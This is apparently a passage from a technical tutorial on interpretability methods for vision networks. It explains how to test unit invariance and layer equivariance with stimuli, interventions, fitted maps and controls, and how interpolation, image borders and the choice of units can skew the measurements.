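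*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, mentions a face detector that responded to both human and lion faces. Anyone who had tested it only on people would have described it too narrowly. An invariance score does not show what else a unit responds to, because a unit that responds to any round, skin-coloured patch would, like a face detector, keep responding when a head tilts.

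The most useful evidence against such a claim is an image that lacks the object but still activates the unit strongly. The search method of Tausani and colleagues can find such images, if they exist, by moving as far as possible from a starting image while preserving the unit's response. It needs only the unit's responses, so it also works on systems whose internal calculations can't be accessed.

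### Symmetric patterns and combined patterns

In InceptionV1, a circle detector is invariant to rotation because a circle looks the same after it rotates. A dog-head detector is invariant to mirroring, even though heads facing left and right look different, because it combines a detector for each.

If a transformation g leaves an image x unchanged (gx = x), that image cannot test invariance to g, because every function gives the same response to x and gx. For example, the circle detector with one weight of 0.5 instead of 1 gives 3.5 for a full circle after every quarter turn, although its response to a single arc changes as the arc is rotated. The firing-rate score starts from inputs that nearly maximize the response, so it could rate this detector as perfectly invariant.

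A test with stimuli can separate the two cases:

1. Find an image that activates the unit strongly, and blank out as much of it as possible without lowering the response.
2. Transform the image and record what share of the response remains.
3. Measure how far the transformed image is from the original, relative to the typical distance between unrelated images treated in the same way.

The table gives invented figures for three units.

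| Unit and stimulus | Response that remains | Relative change in the image | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle detector, circle rotated | 100% | 0.02 | Symmetric pattern |
| Dog-head detector, head mirrored | 95% | 0.9 | Combined patterns |
| Curve detector, curve rotated | 20% | 0.8 | No invariance |

Blanking out the background is essential. Otherwise the scenery around the circle would rotate too, and the large change in the image would make the circle detector seem to combine several patterns.

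A second test is to silence the unit's inputs. If the dog-head unit has one input for each pose, silencing the left-facing input should remove the response to left-facing heads and leave the response to right-facing heads intact. In a circle detector with four equal weights, silencing one arc detector lowers the response to a circle from 4 to 3, whichever way the circle is turned.

These tests require a transformation chosen in advance. Finding other patterns that a unit responds to requires a varied set of strongly activating images, but according to the survey, searches from different random starting points often converge on similar images. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* illustrates this problem using two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes at one position, while a complex cell responds to the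 same stripes at any position. If a complex cell adds up slightly uneven simple cells, its response can stay above 80% of its maximum at every position and still have a single peak. Searching for the image that activates a cell most then returns one striped patch for either kind, which doesn't show the difference between them.

The researchers' own method avoids this by rewarding the smallest distance between any two images in a batch. Rewarding the average distance would not guarantee good coverage. For example, stripes at positions of 0, 0, 180 and 180 degrees in their cycle are 120 degrees apart on average, and so are stripes at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The smallest separation is 0 degrees in the first set and 90 degrees in the second.

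This method revealed a unit in VGG-19 that responded to a dark grid at any position and in any orientation. Another unit in the same layer responded only to a circular shape in the lower half of its patch, but the shape's size and colour could vary. The early layers of ResNet-50 had far fewer position-invariant units, although both networks had learned to classify the same photographs. An interpreter should therefore not assume that an invariance found in one architecture exists in another.

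### What equivariance predicts

If a layer is equivariant, an interpreter can predict its responses to a transformed image. In a family of detectors, the interpreter can also infer one member's behaviour from another's. For example, given the responses of the 0° curve detector from the first section, the 90° detector should respond to curves at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees with 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.0. If its response at 270 degrees is actually 0.6, it also detects curves at that orientation, much as the double curve detectors of InceptionV1 respond to two orientations.

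Olah and colleagues suggest testing predictions about a family of detectors by rotating images that activate one member. Some families lack a member, so success with a few detectors does not show that the family is complete.

The prediction extends only to the properties that were checked. Rotating curves can show that ten detectors respond to rotation in the same way, but not that all ten are unaffected by colour or that the same distracting shapes activate them. This limit matters because much of the detailed work on curve detectors covered only one of them.

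### Interventions as evidence of use

A layer can be exactly equivariant even if later layers don't use the relation. To show that they use it, an interpreter has to intervene by changing responses inside the network and recording the effect on later layers.

Lenc and Vedaldi's task-oriented test was such an intervention. Accuracy recovered, which shows that later layers can use the mapped responses. The map was trained partly on the correct labels, so a map fitted only to responses gives less confounded evidence.

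Replacing the whole representation f(x) with M_g f(x) tests whether the map preserves everything that later layers need. Even if M_g f(x) equals f(gx) exactly, the replacement doesn't show whether those layers treat the members of a detector family as versions of one pattern, because it has the same effect as transforming the image. To find that out, we have to change only the family's responses within the layer.

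Suppose two mirrored edge detectors give responses of 3 and 0 to an image. Three later units all respond with 3 but use different inputs.

| Input of the later unit | Normal response | Both edge detectors silenced | Their responses exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of both edge detectors | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only the first edge detector | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A different, invariant unit | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the unit that adds both detectors stops responding when they are silenced but keeps its response when their responses are swapped. Either intervention alone would have left two candidates. If the later units also form an oriented family, swapping the earlier responses should swap the later ones.

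A deliberately wrong map is a useful control. For a circle detector, the correct map for a quarter turn moves the response to an arc from the top of the patch to the right-hand side, and from the channel for top arcs to the channel for right-hand arcs. The detector's response stays at 1. If we change the channel but not the position, its response should fall to 0, because the detector has no weight for a right-hand arc at the top. If the response persisted under both maps, that would mean the later unit does not depend on this pairing of channel and position.

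Setting units' responses to zero can also create combinations of responses that no image produces, and later layers may then behave unusually. Using responses from another image instead of zeros reduces this problem.

### Invariance scores depend on the choice of units

In the example with two pixels, the sum unit is invariant and the difference unit is not. We can replace them with two new units, one that gives half the sum of their responses and one that gives half the difference. These weighted sums can be inverted, so the layer still holds the same information. The table shows the responses to three images before and after mirroring.

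| Unit | Pixels (3, 1) | Pixels (2, 6) | Pixels (7, 5) | NV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, a + b | 4 → 4 | 8 → 8 | 12 → 12 | 0 |
| Difference, a − b | 2 → −2 | −4 → 4 | 2 → −2 | 1.33 |
| First new unit | 3 → 1 | 2 → 6 | 7 → 5 | 0.57 |
| Second new unit | 1 → 3 | 6 → 2 | 5 → 7 | 0.57 |

The original layer has one perfectly invariant unit and the new layer has none, but a linear feature-space map exists for both. The map reverses the sign of the difference in the original layer and swaps the two responses in the new one.

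This holds for any invertible matrix P that mixes the units of a layer. If f(gx) = M_g f(x), then

P f(gx) = P M_g f(x) = (P M_g P⁻¹) P f(x),

so P M_g P⁻¹ is a linear map for the mixed responses. More specific properties of the map can change. A permutation may become a dense matrix, which a sparse fit would miss, and an orthogonal map may stop being orthogonal, which lowers CKA.

An interpreter can avoid the dependence on units by looking for invariant weighted sums. If w is a row of weights and w M_g = w, the sum w f(x) has the same value before and after the transformation. The weights (1, 0) have this property in the original layer, and the weights (1, 1) have it in the new layer. Both sums equal a + b. Mixing the units does not change the number of independent sums of this kind.

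Individual neurons still have a special role, because mixing their responses before ReLU generally changes what the network computes. After ReLU, the next layer takes weighted sums, so changing its weights could undo any invertible linear mixing. The special role therefore does not guarantee that each neuron represents one pattern.

A channel's score in one network does not apply to the same-numbered channel in another. Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one classifier to the later layers of AlexNet, which had learned from the same photographs. With the channels connected directly, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of images. Adding a fitted linear layer, called a stitching layer, between the two parts lowered the error to between 43% and 46% when they joined the networks after any of the first four convolutional layers, and to 50% after the fifth. AlexNet's own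 error was 43%. The networks had therefore learned compatible information in different channels. A different channel order would be enough to explain why the direct connection failed, so the result does not show that the units are arbitrary mixtures.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Gorton writes that, because of superposition, interpreters no longer favour analysing individual neurons. A neuron that responds to both round spots and vertical edges will look invariant to rotation on images of spots but not on images of edges, so its score depends on the mix of images. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such patterns, so scores for their features can be easier to interpret.

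But these features depend on choices too. An autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has units, and its encoder is non-linear, so the argument about invertible mixing does not apply. Erdogan and Lucic point out that different sets of features can fit the same responses equally well, and that symmetric data make this worse. A standard autoencoder needs a separate direction for every orientation of a pattern. With too few features, it may match none of the true ones, and with many more, its features may overlap heavily. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that standard autoencoders reconstructed their artificial data well using such mismatched features. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that a feature is the right unit to score.

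The encoder can also create the invariance. Suppose a layer has a single unit whose response, d = a − b, changes sign when the image is mirrored. An encoder with one hidden layer can compute ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d), which equals the absolute value of d and is therefore invariant. Erdogan and Lucic train encoders of this depth to be invariant, so the resulting invariance belongs to the network and autoencoder together. To claim that the network had already computed it, an interpreter would need to find an invariant neuron or an invariant weighted sum of the layer's responses.

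Fitting M_g to the original responses is safer for a claim about the whole layer. Features can then help describe what the map exchanges, and the evidence for M_g does not change if two autoencoders give different families.

### Held-out images and amounts

An interpreter needs to test a fitted map on new images and on new amounts of the transformation. If an interpreter fits maps for rotations of 0, 30 and 60 degrees and claims a rule for the whole range, the rule should predict the responses at 45 degrees.

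Applying a map repeatedly also tests composition, provided that the fit did not already include the result. Erdogan and Lucic fit one matrix to all multiples of a quarter turn at once, so they also optimised its accuracy for a half turn. If they had fitted it only to quarter turns, applying it twice would have tested composition independently.

### Untrained networks

Testing an untrained network of the same design shows which scores can occur without learning. If the network gives every image probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49, its output hardly changes under rotation because it is nearly the same for all images. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that this happened in their untrained networks.

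In the study of VGG-19, the same control supports a positive claim. The researchers examined all 256 channels of one layer. Adding the diversity term let them make the closest pair of images between two and 100 times as different while keeping the average response above 90% of its maximum. Units with random weights allowed much less variety. The researchers first rescaled both networks' responses and image distances to a common starting value so that differences in scale wouldn't affect the comparison.

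Starting weights affect measured invariance even when all the networks are trained. Kvinge and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to recognise ships in overhead images. Networks that started from random weights had more invariant final representations, measured by Euclidean distance, than those that started from weights learned on ImageNet. An interpreter should therefore compare networks with similar starting weights before attributing a difference in invariance to architecture.

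The choice of distance measure can also affect how networks rank. Kvinge and colleagues compared the invariance to mirroring of two networks trained with labels and two trained without, SimCLR and DINO. SimCLR, whose training rewards similar responses to altered copies of an image, was the most invariant under both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. DINO's rank relative to the two networks trained with labels depended on the measure. The claim that SimCLR was the most invariant of the four is therefore more secure than any claim about DINO's rank.

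### Interpolation and image borders

Rotating a digital image by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees requires interpolation, which estimates new pixel values from their neighbours and blurs fine detail. For example, shifting a row of alternating 0s and 1s by half a pixel turns every value into 0.5. A detector for fine stripes would stop responding, even if its response did not depend on their position. One can estimate this effect by rotating an image by 45 degrees and back, then comparing the response with the original one. Interpolating twice exaggerates the effect, but a large change warns that blurring may account for some of the apparent lack of invariance.

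Schlesinger and colleagues measured the interpolation artefact without a network by computing 1 − CKA between raw pixels and their rotated versions. For digits on a 29 × 29 pixel grid, it was zero at quarter turns and about 0.00012 at the other multiples of 22.5 degrees. A steerable layer's responses gave values about three times as large, and both effects disappeared on finer grids. The researchers had found errors of 0.04 to 0.51 in steerable networks at rotations between the built-in angles. Those errors were hundreds or thousands of times larger than the pixel baseline, so interpolation cannot explain them.

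This baseline applies only to CKA, which is insensitive to such damage. At angles between grid positions, the true equivariance error was 100 to 1,000 times the CKA error. Each measure therefore needs its own estimate of the artefact.

Borders cause a separate problem. When a square image turns by 45 degrees inside a frame of the same size, its corners leave the frame and about 17% of the frame is left blank. A network might respond to the blank corners or their edges rather than to the rotated object. Kvinge and colleagues put a circular mask on every image, including the unrotated ones, so that all versions show the same region. Gorton applied a similar mask to the grid of positions within a layer. The largest circle inside a square leaves out about 21% of the square's area, so the results do not cover the corners.

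Bruintjes and colleagues note that borders and pooling can break equivariance even under mirroring and quarter turns, which need no interpolation. A claim about learned detectors should therefore hold for patterns near the centre as well as for whole images.

### The spread over units

Very different layers can have the same average score over their units. An average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean that every channel is half invariant, or that half the channels are fully invariant and the rest not at all. The layer averages of Bruintjes and colleagues are suitable for comparing layers but do not distinguish these cases. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, 22% of the channels were invariant to quarter turns, so it would be wrong to claim either that the layer is invariant or that it has no invariant channels.

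Error bars that describe variation between networks do not show how much the units within a layer differ. For example, Kvinge and colleagues give intervals over ten trained networks, which show how reproducible a layer's average is. To support a claim about typical units, an interpreter should show the distribution of scores across units and explain how any illustrated examples were selected.

### Claims, evidence and refuting results

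| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A unit is invariant to a transformation | Little change in response over a stated range on new images, in a unit that is selective | The response changes substantially within that range |
| A layer has lost information about the transformation | Flexible classifiers trained on the whole representation fail to recover it | A classifier recovers it from new images |
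| A unit represents an object | Strong responses to varied images of the object and weak responses to other images | Many images without the object activate the unit strongly |
| A unit's invariance comes from combining patterns | The response remains high when the transformation clearly changes the isolated pattern | The isolated pattern looks the same after the transformation |
| A layer is equivariant with a linear map | One linear map per transformation predicts responses to new images much better than the average response and shuffled pairs | No linear map can fit, for example because equal responses become different after the transformation |
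| Units form a complete detector family | Every member responds to transformed patterns as the rule predicts | A member is missing or has an additional preferred pattern |
| Later layers pool a detector family | Silencing the family changes their responses, but exchanging its members' responses according to M_g does not | Silencing has no effect, or the exchange changes their responses |
| Training produced the property | Better scores than untrained networks of the same design, after checks for insensitivity and image artefacts | Untrained networks show the property equally well |
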